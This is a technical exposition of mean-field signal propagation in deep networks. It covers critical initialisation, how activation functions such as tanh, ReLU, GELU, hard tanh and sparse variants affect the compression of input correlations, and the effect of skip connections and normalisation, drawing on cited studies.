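Roberts and Yaida sort activation functions by what happens to small signals. For a smooth φ with φ(0) = 0, they set σb² = 0 and σw² = 1/φ'(0)², which makes both χ1 and F' equal to one at q = 0. Close to zero the variance map is then

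F(q) ≈ q + a q², with a = φ'''(0)/φ'(0) + ¾ (φ''(0)/φ'(0))²

The sign of a determines the class. It is negative for tanh (a = −2) and the sine function, and their signals shrink as 1/ℓ. Squared distances between nearby inputs of equal size shrink at the same rate, so the angles between them do not vanish, but differences in signal size decay as 1/ℓ². For SiLU a is 3/4 and for GELU it is 6/π, so small signals grow away from zero. These functions form the half-stable classes, so called because their other critical point, at a nonzero signal size, attracts signals from one side only. Linear, ReLU and leaky ReLU functions have straight-line variance maps and make up the scale-invariant class.

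The remaining functions have no critical point. Besides the sigmoid and softplus, these include powers such as x² and x³, which have zero slope at the origin. Subtracting ½ from the sigmoid gives ½ tanh(x/2), which has a critical point at σw² = 16 and no bias. Subtracting log 2 from softplus does not give a usable critical point, because a is positive and there is no second critical point to stop the signal from growing, so it diverges.

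The two definitions disagree most about tanh. A tanh network with weight variance 1.761 and bias variance 0.050 is critical if the only condition is χ1 = 1. It is not critical under the stricter definition, which for tanh allows only weight variance 1 and bias variance 0. The signal fades at that setting, so the stricter definition is too narrow for someone who wants a nonzero steady signal and preserved small distances.

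The condition χ1 = 1 alone can also be too weak, as it is for ReLU. At σw² = 2, ReLU's stretch factor χ1 is one for any bias variance σb², but if σb² is positive, the signal size grows by σb² in every layer and never converges. Roberts and Yaida call this semi-criticality because the growth is linear rather than exponential.

### Why GELU and SiLU are awkward

GELU multiplies x by the probability that a standard Gaussian is below x, and SiLU multiplies x by its sigmoid. Both resemble a smoothed ReLU, and the formulas give plausible variances for both. For GELU at q* = 1, they give σw² = 2.19 and σb² = 0.067, with χ1 = 1.

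However, the stability check fails because the slope F'(q*) is 1.067, which is above 1. A one per cent error in the signal size therefore grows to about 25 per cent after 50 layers. A signal that starts slightly below q* falls to another steady value near 0.25, where χ1 is 0.78 and the network is in the ordered phase. One that starts slightly above q* grows without limit, and χ1 rises to about 1.1, which puts the network in the chaotic phase. The fixed-bias iteration does not detect this instability because it solves for q* without running the variance map.

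Stable points exist at larger signals, but the signal converges to them slowly. At q* = 5, GELU has σw² = 1.966, σb² = 0.214 and a slope of 0.990, so a deviation takes about 100 layers to fall by a factor of e. At the half-stable GELU point, a signal one unit above the steady value of 3.56 shrinks by less than 0.001 per layer. Both functions behave almost like ReLU at these signal sizes. In a network of ordinary depth, the signal keeps roughly the size it had in the first layer, so the practitioner has to set its size through that layer.

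Initialising them as if they were ReLU does not work either. With He initialisation, σw² = 2 and no biases, a GELU signal of size 2 falls to about 0.01 by layer 19. It then roughly halves in every layer, because GELU is approximately linear for small signals, with a slope of one half. Roberts and Yaida conclude that anyone who wants a smooth activation function should use tanh, though their advice concerns plain networks, in which nothing rescales the signal between layers.

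### What the library defaults do to a tanh network

The common rules differ mainly in σw², which is 1 for LeCun initialisation and 2 for He initialisation. For Glorot initialisation it is 1 between layers of equal width, 1.33 where the width halves and 0.67 where it doubles. By default, PyTorch draws the weights of a linear layer with n inputs uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n. This is the old heuristic that Glorot and Bengio criticised, and it gives σw² = 1/3. PyTorch draws the biases from the same interval, so σb² is 1/(3n).

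The next table shows values calculated from the mean-field maps for a wide tanh network with 50 layers. The inputs have mean square one, and the PyTorch row assumes a width of 1,000. The gradient column gives the squared length of the gradient at layer 1 divided by its squared length at layer 50. The last column gives the correlation at layer 50 between two inputs whose initial correlation is 0.99.

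| Rule | σw² | σb² | Signal size at layer 50 | Squared gradient | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch default | 1/3 | 0.00033 | 0.0005 | 2 × 10⁻²⁴ | 1.00 |
| LeCun, or Glorot at equal widths | 1 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.99 |
| He | 2 | 0 | 0.62 | about 60 | about 0.5 |
| Critical line, first layer rescaled | 1.761 | 0.050 | 0.57 | 1 | 0.99 |

PyTorch's default initialisation puts the network deep in the ordered phase. The biases maintain a small signal, but it differs between inputs by less than the rounding error of single-precision numbers. In Caesar's training runs on MNIST, tanh networks with 32 layers of 64 neurons reached 11.35 per cent accuracy from this default, which is the accuracy a network would get by answering "one" for every test image. The same architecture reached about 94 per cent with either LeCun or He initialisation.

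LeCun initialisation is at the strict critical point, so its losses are mild. The signal shrinks about a hundredfold and the squared gradient nearly as much, but the network preserves the angle between close inputs. He initialisation, designed for ReLU, puts a tanh network in the chaotic phase with χ1 = 1.11. This has little effect over ten layers, since small squared distances grow less than threefold, but over 50 layers two nearly identical inputs end up about 60 degrees apart.

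The effect of a poor default on performance also depends on the optimiser. In *Criticality analysis of nuclear binding energy neural networks*, Sundberg and Furnstahl (2025) trained networks with two inputs to predict the binding energies of atomic nuclei. With plain stochastic gradient descent, critical variances gave the best performance. An adaptive optimiser, which rescales the step for each parameter, did somewhat better, and tuning the initial variances no longer mattered. Such an optimiser can compensate for gradients that are too small, but it cannot restore differences between inputs that the forward pass has lost.

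### The first layer and the inputs

The calculation of the critical variances assumes that the signal already has size q*. In the first layer its size is σw² m + σb², where m is the mean square of the input's components, which is one for standardised data. In the tanh example, the size then starts at 1.81 and falls through 0.94, 0.72 and 0.64 towards 0.57. Until it settles, the stretch factor is below one, starting at 0.64 for the first of these steps. As a result, the squared length of a gradient that reaches the first layer is less than half of what it would have been if the signal had started at q*.

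Caesar removes this transient by giving the first layer its own weight variance. For data with mean square m = 1, this variance is (q* − σb²)/d, where d is the number of input components. In the tanh example, it is 0.52/d instead of 1.761/d. For other values of m, the same reasoning gives (q* − σb²)/(m d). ReLU has no specific steady value q*, so Caesar uses 1/d, which gives the first hidden layer a signal of size one.

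Standardising the data matters more than this refinement. Suppose a tanh network receives raw pixel values with a mean square of 10,000. The first layer's signal size is about 17,600, and nearly every neuron is saturated. The next layer multiplies the squared gradient by about 0.007. It also magnifies the squared difference between two nearly identical images, relative to the signal, about 70-fold. Later layers bring the signal size back to 0.57, but they cannot undo that distortion.

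For some activation functions, the signal's starting size determines where it ends up. Hayou and colleagues point out that if the variance map is non-decreasing and has several fixed points, every signal that starts below the smallest one converges to it. Rescaling the data, or only the first layer's weights, can bring all inputs below that point. Starting size also matters for half-stable points, which attract signals from only one side. A GELU signal must start above 3.56 to approach its steady value, and a SiLU signal must start below 14.3.

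### Mixing two activation functions

Tanh shrinks small signals and SiLU amplifies them, so a network that contains both might hold them steady. *Competing nonlinearities, criticality, and order-to-chaos transition in deep networks* studies networks in which each neuron is randomly given a fixed activation function, SiLU with probability p and tanh otherwise. In a wide layer, V and P are then weighted averages of their values for the two functions. Applying the blend p·SiLU + (1 − p)·tanh at every neuron would add cross terms and make the balance point harder to calculate.

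With no biases, the slope condition at zero gives

σw² = 1 / (p/4 + 1 − p)

because SiLU has slope 1/2 at the origin and tanh has slope 1. The quadratic terms of V are 3/16 for SiLU and −2 for tanh. They cancel when 3p/16 = 2(1 − p), or p = 32/35, about 0.91, where the weight variance is 35/11, or 3.18. Small signals then keep their size to second order although every neuron is smooth. ReLU cannot play either part, since its quadratic term is zero and has nothing to cancel.

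The value of p that keeps the signal size constant with depth is different for larger signals. In simulated networks with 500 neurons per layer, 20 layers and inputs of variance one, it was about 0.83. This suggests that p can be calibrated without labels or training, by passing a batch of data through random networks with different values of p and keeping the value at which the signal size changes least from layer to layer. On MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, this procedure gave about 0.8.

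Keeping the signal size steady does not automatically preserve distances. Expanding P in the same way gives χ1 ≈ 1 + 2q/11 at p = 32/35. For a signal of size 0.1 this is 1.018, enough to multiply small squared distances by about 2.5 over 50 layers. Anyone who uses a mixture should therefore measure χ1 as well as the signal size. In the paper's training tests, accuracy on both image test sets peaked at an intermediate p. These tests provide little evidence about depth, however, because their networks have two hidden layers, too few for a small error in χ1 to accumulate.

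## Activation functions with kinks or jumps

ReLU has a kink at zero, hard tanh (which clips its input to the range from −1 to 1) has two kinks, and the sign function jumps from −1 to 1. At almost every neuron, two similar inputs fall on the same side of each kink or jump, and a piecewise linear function acts on them as a linear one would. At a few neurons, they fall on opposite sides. How much of the data's geometry the network preserves depends on these few neurons, but χ1 does not include their effect.

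### ReLU's only critical setting

ReLU meets both the size condition and the stretch condition only at (σw², σb²) = (2, 0). Hayou and colleagues call this a weak edge of chaos because their ordinary definition requires all signals to approach one steady size, whereas at (2, 0) each signal keeps its original size. A photograph and its dimmer copy therefore remain distinct at any depth, while in a tanh network their difference in size disappears within about ten layers.

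ReLU preserves directions less well. Without biases, a larger weight variance multiplies all pre-activations by a common factor and doesn't change the angles between them, so the correlation map is the same for every σw². At σw² = 3, distances grow without limit, but the directions of two inputs converge exactly as fast as at σw² = 2. Adding biases only makes them converge faster, so no choice of variances can undo the contraction that the kink causes.

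### The cost of a kink

Suppose two inputs of equal size q have pre-activation vectors at an angle θ, and let a and b be their pre-activations at one neuron. ReLU preserves the difference a − b when both are positive and removes it when both are negative. These two cases are equally likely, and the weight variance of two compensates for the lost half.

This compensation fails at neurons where a and b have opposite signs. There the squared difference is a² + b² + 2|a||b|, but ReLU keeps only the square of whichever number is positive. On average that is half of a² + b², which the weight variance doubles back to a² + b². The term 2|a||b| is gone. Averaging it over all neurons and dividing by 2q gives the exact loss of decorrelation in one layer:

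ε → ε − (sin θ − θ cos θ)/π

For a small angle, a fraction θ/π of the neurons have opposite signs, and at each of them |a||b| is of order qθ². The loss is therefore of order θ³. Since θ² is about 2ε, this becomes

ε → ε − sε^(3/2), with s = 2√2/(3π) ≈ 0.30

Hayou and colleagues reach the same expansion from the correlation map, whose second derivative for ReLU is 1/(π√(1−c²)). They integrate this twice and expand the result around c = 1. Each layer then adds about s/2, or 0.15, to 1/√ε, so that for large depths

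ε ≈ 4/(s²ℓ²) = 9π²/(2ℓ²)

At layer 100 this is about 0.004, compared with about 0.06 for the tanh network with bias variance 0.05. The angle in radians follows θ_ℓ ≈ θ₀/(1 + θ₀ℓ/(3π)).

The next table shows how pairs of inputs change as they pass through both networks in the mean-field limit. The ReLU columns come from the exact map and the tanh column from the compression law for smooth functions.

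| Starting angle | ReLU, layer 10 | ReLU, layer 100 | tanh, layer 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 29° | 4.8° | 20° |
| 60° | 26° | 4.8° | 19° |
| 10° | 8.4° | 3.5° | 9.0° |
| 5° | 4.6° | 2.6° | 4.9° |

The tanh and ReLU networks both make inputs that started far apart hard to tell apart, but only the ReLU network also greatly reduces the distance between close inputs. With a smooth activation function, each layer removes a fraction κε of the squared distance, which is negligible when ε is small. With a kink, the fraction is about 0.3√ε, which shrinks much more slowly as ε decreases. Over 100 layers, two inputs 5 degrees apart lose about 6 per cent of their squared distance in the tanh network and almost three quarters in the ReLU network.

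The slope of the ReLU map at c = 1 is still exactly one, so χ1 = 1 holds for infinitesimal distances. In a network with L layers, it describes a real pair of inputs only if the angle between them is well below 3π/L radians, or 5.4 degrees for 100 layers.

### Vanishing angles at finite width

The infinite-width law is optimistic about real ReLU networks. Jakub and Nica (2023), in *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, calculated how the angle evolves when each layer has n neurons. For small angles and wide layers, the average of ln sin²θ falls in each layer by

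(2/(3π)) θ + ρ(n), where ρ(n) ≈ 2/n

The first term is the effect of the kink. The second comes from random fluctuations within the layer and multiplies the typical angle by about e^(−1/n) per layer, however small the angle already is. The angle therefore shrinks exponentially with depth, whereas the infinite-width theory predicts a decline in proportion to 1/ℓ. The two terms are equal at θ = 3π/n. Since the infinite-width angle is about 3π/ℓ, the second term starts to exceed the first roughly when the network is as deep as it is wide.

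Jakub and Nica checked their formulas on 5,000 random networks with n = 256 neurons per layer and a starting angle of 0.1 radians. At layer 30, the simulated distribution of angles was statistically indistinguishable from their prediction, while the infinite-width rule overestimated the typical angle and predicted no spread. Each layer adds about 8/n to the variance of ln sin²θ, so after 30 layers at this width, a typical network's angle differs from the median by a factor of about 1.5.

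Jakub and Nica also compared their predictions with accuracy after training. For 45 fully connected architectures, they used the layer widths alone to predict the final angle between two perpendicular inputs, then trained each architecture ten times on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Architectures with smaller predicted angles tended to have lower test accuracy, and they suggest using the prediction to discard poor architectures before training. This does not show that small angles cause the lower accuracy, because the architectures with small angles are also the deep and narrow ones, which may do worse for other reasons. Each run also lasted only one pass through the data, which favours networks that learn quickly.

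### Bending without a second derivative

For smooth functions, χ2 = σw² E[φ''²] determines both the compression rate and the growth of curvature. For ReLU it has no useful value, because the slope φ' jumps from zero to one at the kink. This makes φ'' zero everywhere except at the kink, where it is an infinitely narrow spike of area one. Ignoring that point gives χ2 = 0. Rounding the kink off over a small width w instead makes φ'' about 1/w across that width, so E[φ''²] is proportional to w × 1/w², or 1/w, and diverges as w approaches zero.

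Singh and Singh treat non-smooth activation functions as a separate regime, not as a limit of the smooth one. This is correct for studying the network's derivatives at individual points, as they do. They add that a ReLU network can still solve a second-order differential equation in its weak form, which is written with integrals and so does not need a second derivative at every point.

The first reading gives the wrong result for the geometry of a data manifold. With χ2 = 0, the curvature recursion predicts that a critical ReLU layer adds no bending, but the layer does add bending, concentrated in corners. It preserves the length of a short arc on average while bringing the ends of a longer arc closer together, which it can do only by bending the arc.

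As the input moves around a circle centred on the origin, each of the N pre-activations in a ReLU layer crosses zero twice. At each crossing one neuron switches on or off, and the tangent of the curve in the next layer turns abruptly by an angle of order 1/√N. The 2N corners add up to a total turning of about 2√(πN) radians. For 1,000 neurons that is 112 radians, or about 18 full turns after a single layer, compared with one for the original circle. For 100,000 neurons it would be ten times as much. For a smooth φ, the total turning approaches a fixed value as the width grows. In the mean-field limit of a ReLU network, the corners are so dense that the tangent changes direction like a random walk, at no definite rate, so the curvature 1/R does not exist.

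Lengths and volumes remain well defined when the activation function has kinks, because they need only first derivatives. A ReLU network is piecewise linear. It divides the input space into regions, and within each region a fixed set of neurons is active and the network is a linear map plus a constant. The Jacobian J is therefore constant within a region, and so is the metric JᵀJ, which gives the length of a small step after it has passed through the network. The length of a curve is the sum of its lengths in the regions it crosses, and the volume of a manifold is a similar sum. On average, a wide layer at (2, 0) preserves squared lengths in each region.

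Benfenati and Marta (2024), in *A singular Riemannian Geometry Approach to Deep Neural Networks III*, formalise this for layers that are differentiable everywhere except on a set of measure zero. Their metric may be singular, meaning that a curve can have length zero even though its points differ. This happens when the network maps the whole curve to one output, as a ReLU layer does wherever all its neurons are off. Hanin, Jeong and Rolnick's theorems on ReLU networks of finite width concern lengths and volumes of this kind. The curvature calculation assumes a metric that varies smoothly from point to point, which is not available here.

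### Why a jump rules out criticality

The sign function returns 1 for positive numbers and −1 for negative ones. If the network has no biases, its correlation map is

c → (2/π) arcsin c

The slope of this map is 2/(π√(1−c²)), which is infinite at c = 1. This again comes from the fraction θ/π of neurons at which the two inputs produce pre-activations of opposite signs. When the inputs are close, both pre-activations at these neurons are near zero, so the ReLU outputs differ only slightly, but the sign function's outputs always differ by 2. The decorrelation therefore grows from ε to about 0.9√ε in one layer. A pair with an initial correlation of 0.999999 falls to 0.973 after two layers and 0.30 after six.

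Biases cannot make a sign network critical, because they only multiply its infinite slope χ1 by the positive factor σw²/(σw² + σb²). No pair of variances therefore gives χ1 = 1, and every sign network is chaotic at short distances. The formula χ1 = σw² E[φ'²] is misleading here. Since φ' is zero away from the jump, evaluating the formula numerically gives zero, which would wrongly place the network deep in the ordered phase. Zero is the correct value for gradients, however, so a sign network cannot learn by ordinary backpropagation.

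Breaks in higher derivatives matter less, as the following comparison shows.

| Where φ breaks | Example | Leading change in ε per layer | Result at χ1 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In φ itself | Sign function | ε becomes about 0.9√ε | χ1 = 1 is impossible |
| In the slope φ' | ReLU, hard tanh | Loss of order ε^(3/2) | ε falls as 1/ℓ² |
| In φ'' only | ELU | Loss of κε² | ε falls as 1/ℓ |
| Nowhere | tanh | Loss of κε² | ε falls as 1/ℓ |

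Hayou and colleagues prove the result in the third row. The standard form of ELU has a continuous slope, and the jump in its second derivative adds only a term of order ε^(5/2), which is too small to change the law.

### Hard tanh

Kinks away from zero do less harm because fewer pre-activations lie near them. The expansion for ReLU also applies to any piecewise linear function. A kink at x = a, where the slope changes by Δ, contributes ReLU's coefficient of 0.30 multiplied by (σw²/2) Δ² e^(−a²/(2q*)).

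Hard tanh has kinks at −1 and 1. Unlike ReLU, it has a fixed scale, so its critical variances form a line. At q* = 0.5 they are σw² = 1.187 and σb² = 0.060. The two kinks together have 44 per cent of ReLU's effect, and ε at layer 100 tends towards 0.02, between the values for ReLU and tanh. At q* = 0.1 the network clips only about 0.2 per cent of its pre-activations. A decorrelation of 0.5 is then still above 0.43 after 100 layers, but the drawback is that the network starts out almost linear.

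Hard tanh also keeps the signal size stable. The slope of the variance map is F'(q*) = χ1 + σw² E[φφ'']. For any piecewise linear function, φ'' consists of spikes at the kinks, so E[φφ''] is the sum over the kinks of the value of φ times the change in slope times the Gaussian density. Hard tanh flattens at 1, where φ is positive and the change in slope is negative, and by symmetry the kink at −1 contributes the same amount. The second term is therefore negative, which reduces the slope of the variance map to 0.51 at q* = 0.5.

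### Sparse activations, where χ1 = 1 is not enough

If most neurons in a layer output zero, a computer can skip much of the next layer's work. *Deep Neural Network Initialization with Sparsity Inducing Activations* (Price, Daultry Ball and colleagues, 2024) studies two functions that produce such zeros. Shifted ReLU returns max(0, x − τ) for a threshold τ. Soft thresholding returns zero between −τ and τ and moves all other numbers towards zero by τ. Both functions have a setting with χ1 = 1 for any desired share of zeros, but very deep networks with either function still failed to train.

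Both functions are zero at their kinks, so the sum over kinks is zero and the slope of the variance map, F'(q*), equals χ1. Setting χ1 to one therefore sets this slope to one as well, and a slope of one does not pull the signal back to q*. For ReLU this is harmless because F is a straight line. Price and colleagues show that with a positive threshold F curves upwards, so signals below q* approach it and signals above it move further away.

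A shifted ReLU that sets 85 per cent of the neurons to zero at q* = 1 has a threshold of 1.04 and critical variances σw² = 6.67 and σb² = 0.54. A signal that starts 10 per cent too large doubles in size after about 27 layers. By then χ1 is 1.5 and rising towards 3.3, and the gradients explode. Deviations of this size are unavoidable. In a layer of 300 neurons, random fluctuations alone shift the signal size by about 13 per cent, because so few neurons carry the signal.

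Price and colleagues fix this by clipping the output at a ceiling m. Clipping adds a kink where φ reaches m and its slope drops, as in hard tanh. This brings F'(q*) below one while χ1 stays at one. With clipping, fully connected networks matched the accuracy of ordinary ReLU networks at 85 per cent sparsity. Convolutional networks, in which neurons share weights across positions in an image, matched it at 70 per cent and lost four percentage points at 85 per cent.

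The choice of ceiling matters because a high one barely clips the activations. Dent and Tanner (2026), in *How Controlling the Variance can Improve Training Stability of Sparsely Activated DNNs and CNNs*, trained networks with 100 layers of 300 neurons on MNIST. At 85 per cent sparsity and a steady signal size of q* = 1, accuracy was 91 per cent with a ceiling that gave a slope F'(q*) of 0.7, and 11 per cent, about the level of guessing, with one that gave 0.9. They recommend a slope of 0.7 and a larger q* of 2 or 3. At 90 per cent sparsity and a slope of 0.7, accuracy was 75 per cent for q* = 1, 61 per cent for q* = 2 and 89 per cent for q* = 3.

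Dent and Tanner's recipe for a larger q* increases the threshold and the ceiling in proportion to √q* and leaves the weight variance unchanged. A network with q* = 3 is therefore the network with q* = 1 with every pre-activation multiplied by √3. The same relative fluctuation in signal size has the same effect on χ1 in both, so the initial network is no more stable. This does not fit Dent and Tanner's explanation that a larger q* helps by making the variance map more symmetric around its fixed point and χ1 less sensitive to changes in signal size. With larger signals, a gradient step of the same nominal size changes the output more, which may be why the networks with larger q* learned faster. A test that adjusted the learning rate for each q* would separate the two explanations.

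### A leaky slope that depends on depth

A kink can also be made gentler. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a slope α instead of setting them to zero, which reduces the change in slope at the kink from 1 to 1 − α. At its critical point, σw² = 2/(1+α²) with no biases, the correlation map is

c → c + k (sin θ − θ cos θ)/π, with k = (1−α)²/(1+α²)

where θ is the angle whose cosine is c. This is the ReLU map with the kink's effect multiplied by k. Signal sizes stay constant and χ1 stays at one for every α, so α is free for another purpose.

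Zhang, Botev and Martens (2022), in *Deep Learning without Shortcuts*, use it to fix the compression over the whole network. They choose a target η, usually 0.9 or 0.95, for the correlation between two perpendicular inputs after the last layer. Then they apply the map L times starting from c = 0 and adjust α by bisection until the result is η. An ordinary ReLU network reaches a correlation of 0.9 after about 12 layers. For a 100-layer network, the same target requires k = 0.14, which gives α = 0.57 and σw² = 1.51. For 50 layers α is 0.43, and for 1,000 layers it is 0.84.

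The 100-layer network then compresses its inputs about as much as a 12-layer ReLU network would. Two inputs 5 degrees apart end up 4.4 degrees apart, whereas with ordinary ReLU they would end up 2.6 degrees apart. As L grows, each layer becomes closer to linear, but the whole network approaches a fixed nonlinear map. The 1/ℓ² law still holds for any fixed α, so the slope suits only the depth it was computed for.

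Little theory supports the choice of target. Zhang and colleagues prove that the correlation map of the whole network differs from the identity by at most 4η or 1 + η, whichever is smaller. At η = 0.9 this bound is 1.9, just below 2, the most that any two correlations can differ. They chose 0.9 and 0.95 because these values worked in training. A much smaller η would preserve more of the geometry but leave the network close to linear.

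### Smooth substitutes

Another way to avoid the ε^(3/2) loss is to use an activation function without a kink. For such functions, Zhang and colleagues set the second derivative of the correlation map at c = 1, which equals 2κ, to τ/L, where τ is now a small constant such as 0.3 and not a threshold. The total compression over the L layers then doesn't depend on L. With τ = 0.3, a decorrelation of 0.5 falls only to about 0.47.

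To reach this value, they replace φ(x) with γ(φ(αx + β) + δ) and solve numerically for the four constants so that a signal of size one keeps its size, the variance map and the correlation map both have slope one, and the second derivative of the correlation map is τ/L. The shifts β and δ make even softplus usable, though it has no critical initialisation of its own. The method does not work for leaky ReLU because the second derivative of its correlation map is infinite.

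*Competing nonlinearities, criticality, and order-to-chaos transition in deep networks* has a similar aim. It randomly mixes tanh and SiLU neurons, which are smooth, to imitate the constant signal size of ReLU without the loss that ReLU's kink causes for pairs of nearby inputs.

### Do skip connections and normalisation make the kink harmless?

Very deep ReLU networks are common in practice, but most of them contain skip connections and normalisation layers, which rescale the signals between layers and may compensate for a worse initialisation. Their widespread use therefore does not show that initialisation is unimportant.

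This is largely right for skip connections, and the correlation map shows why. Suppose each block adds w times its input to √(1−w²) times the output of its ReLU layers. A share w² of the squared signal then bypasses the kink, and the loss in each block is multiplied by 1 − w², which is 0.19 for w = 0.9. Leaky ReLU has the same effect. Zhang and colleagues prove that a plain leaky network with negative slope α has the same correlation map as a ReLU network with skip connections of a suitable weight, and comparing the two maps gives w² = 2α/(1+α²).

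Dividing each layer's output by √L before adding it to the input is essential. Hayou and colleagues show that without this scaling, ε still falls as 1/ℓ², but with a larger constant. With a weight variance of two, the loss in ε per layer is halved and ε at a given depth is four times as large, but the signal size doubles in every layer. With the scaling, two inputs 60 degrees apart end up about 54 degrees apart at any large depth, and the signal size grows less than threefold in total.

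Normalisation alone is a weaker remedy. Layer normalisation rescales each input's pre-activations to a standard size, but a critical ReLU network already preserves size, and in a wide network the rescaling doesn't change the angles between inputs. Batch normalisation does separate inputs, because it also subtracts the average over a batch. However, Zhang and colleagues cite a proof that it makes gradients explode in deep networks without skip connections.

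Their experiments on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, mostly agree. With stochastic gradient descent, ReLU networks with 101 layers and no skip connections reached 42 per cent accuracy without normalisation, 43 per cent with batch normalisation and 29 per cent with layer normalisation. But at 50 layers, batch normalisation raised accuracy from 64 to 73 per cent. Their remark that normalisation makes no significant difference therefore holds mainly for the stronger optimiser they also tested. With skip connections but no normalisation, the 50-layer ReLU network reached 75 per cent, close to the 76 per cent of a standard network with both. Leaky slopes chosen for the depth recovered much of the lost accuracy without either.

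Plain ReLU networks can also train at great depth, although the kink puts them at a disadvantage. Hayou and colleagues trained fully connected networks with 200 layers of 300 neurons on MNIST from critical initialisations. After ten passes through the data, accuracy was 67 per cent for ReLU, 90 for tanh and 96 for ELU. After 100 passes, it was 94 per cent for ReLU, 97 for tanh and 98 for ELU. On CIFAR-10, ReLU was still behind after 100 passes, with 37 per cent against 44 for tanh. A ten-layer ReLU network distorts the geometry much less. Two inputs that start 5 degrees apart are still 4.6 degrees apart after ten layers, and He initialisation alone is usually adequate.

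## Choosing a point on the critical line

Unlike ReLU, tanh has a line of critical variances. Every point on it preserves small distances, so the user still has to decide how strongly each layer should bend the data. The steady signal size q* determines the amount of bending, and the user can set q* by choosing the bias variance σb², since the two rise together along the line.

### Nonlinearity against preservation

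Tanh is almost straight near zero. At q* = 0.05 a typical pre-activation is about 0.22, and tanh shrinks it by less than two per cent, so the network starts out nearly linear. At q* = 0.82 a typical pre-activation is about 0.91, and tanh reduces it by a fifth.

The next table compares four critical points for a wide, 50-layer tanh network, using values calculated from the mean-field maps. The nonlinear share is the fraction of the variance of a layer's outputs that the best straight-line fit to tanh does not explain. The last column shows what happens to two inputs that start with a correlation of zero.

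| q* | σb² | Nonlinear share per layer | κL for 50 layers | Correlation at layer 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.00013 | 0.1% | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| 0.22 | 0.0060 | 1.3% | 2.2 | 0.63 |
| 0.57 | 0.050 | 4.1% | 8.1 | 0.87 |
| 0.82 | 0.104 | 5.8% | 13 | 0.92 |

The nonlinear share and the compression grow together because both come from the curvature of φ. For small signals the compression rate κ is about 2q*², so halving q* cuts κ to roughly a quarter.

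Making q* as small as possible best preserves the geometry, but it also makes the network nearly linear, and a linear network is too simple for most tasks. Training can add nonlinearity later by enlarging the weights, so a nearly linear start hinders learning without preventing it. Experiments are needed to measure how much, since the mean-field maps describe only the untrained network.

### Small biases and wide linear regions

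Hayou and colleagues favour a small bias variance. They show that the correlation map approaches the identity as σb² goes to zero along the critical line, so the network preserves all angles, not only small ones, through more layers.

Murray, Abrol and Tanner (2021), in *Activation function design for deep networks*, change the activation function instead. They prove that a φ with a large enough linear region around zero, relative to the bias variance, can prevent both the convergence of correlations and vanishing or exploding gradients. In such a network most pre-activations fall where φ'' is zero, which makes κ small. They report that this let them train networks with much larger bias variances than before, and that the shape of φ outside the linear region made little difference.

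These two recommendations are closely related. If we stretch tanh tenfold in both directions, to 10 tanh(x/10), and multiply the bias variance by 100, we get the same network with every pre-activation ten times larger. The compression depends only on the size of the signal relative to the linear region. A bias variance of 0.05 is therefore large for tanh but tiny for a function that stays linear up to 10.

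### The line of uniformity

Saturation sets an upper limit on q*. If the signal is large, most tanh outputs lie close to −1 or 1, where the slope is nearly zero, so little gradient passes through those units. Bukva, de Gier and colleagues (2023), in *Criticality versus uniformity in deep neural networks*, looked for the point between the linear and saturated regimes where a layer's outputs spread most evenly between −1 and 1.

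They measured the distance from a uniform distribution by the relative entropy, which is zero when two distributions coincide. For Gaussian pre-activations of variance q*, it equals

½ ln(8πq*) + π²/(24q*) − 2

Setting the derivative of the relative entropy to zero gives a minimum at q* = π²/12, or about 0.822. The relative entropy there is 0.014, compared with 0.72 at q* = 0.22. All pairs of variances with a steady signal of 0.822 lie on the straight line σb² = 0.822 − 0.359σw², which Bukva and colleagues call the line of uniformity. It crosses the critical line at σw² = 2.00 and σb² = 0.104.

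Bukva and colleagues reason that a uniform distribution has the highest entropy, so a network with uniform outputs should be the most expressive. This argument is weak because the distribution describes how the outputs for a single input are spread over the neurons, and it is the same for every input. The line of uniformity also runs through the ordered phase, where the outputs are just as evenly spread even though they are practically the same for all inputs. Consistent with this, uniformity made no visible difference away from the critical line in their 300-layer networks, because accuracy was poor everywhere off that line.

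Their experiments on the critical line do support an upper limit. They trained tanh networks with 100 layers of 784 neurons on MNIST for 30 and 100 passes through the data, at many points along the line and with a range of learning rates. At weight variances below the crossing, all points outside the nearly linear regime trained equally well. With learning rates of about 0.001, accuracy began to drop near a weight variance of 2.5, where q* is about 1.45. Smaller learning rates moved the drop to weight variances up to ten times that of the crossing. The decline was more gradual on greyscale versions of the CIFAR-10 photographs.

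The line of uniformity is therefore a rough indicator of saturation, not an optimum. Two further tests fit this reading. SiLU does not saturate for large positive inputs, and 40-layer SiLU networks showed no decline at critical weight variances from 1.97 to 3.4. In tanh networks with a single hidden layer of eight neurons, accuracy stayed level and then fell, but the fall began at about twice the predicted weight variance.

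### The argument for the end point

Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille (2026), in *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality*, reach the most restrictive answer. They argue that only the end of the line, which for tanh is (1, 0), can in practice carry correlations to infinite depth. They take the width to infinity first and the depth second, and they make four assumptions about the activation function:

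- φ is bounded and differentiable, with φ(0) = 0 and a positive slope at zero.
- The mean square of its output, E[φ²], increases with the signal size q.
- The ratio E[φ²]/q decreases with q.
- A larger covariance between two pre-activations always produces a larger covariance between the outputs.

Tanh, erf and the sine function meet all four. ReLU, GELU and SiLU do not, since they are unbounded.

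Under these assumptions, the signal size and the covariance of any two inputs both settle at fixed values. If q* is above zero, only finitely many final covariances are possible, so the final correlation cannot preserve the inputs' original similarity. Everywhere on the critical line except its end, the final correlation is one for every pair. At q* = 0, the covariance and the signal size both go to zero, but their ratio, the correlation, can still depend on the inputs.

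For tanh, the signal fades to zero only if there are no biases and the weight variance is at most one. Below one, the correlation would survive in exact arithmetic, but in Combette and colleagues' experiments the signal became too small for floating-point numbers after a few dozen layers. At exactly one, the end point of the critical line, the signal decays slowly, as 1/(2ℓ) at layer ℓ, and stays usable at any realistic depth.

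The signal at this point is also small enough to protect the correlations between inputs. Layer ℓ changes the correlation of two inputs by an amount of order q², or 1/ℓ², so the total change stays bounded however deep the network is. This also requires φ''(0) = 0. Without that condition, the change per layer is of order 1/ℓ, the total diverges, and every pair ends at a correlation of one half or one, wherever it started.

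For tanh with standardised inputs, the mean-field maps give a small total change: a correlation of 0.5 falls to about 0.44 and stays there. About four fifths of this change happens in the first four layers, and the rest of the network is almost linear. A network initialised at the end point thus preserves similarities at great depth because most of its layers barely change them.

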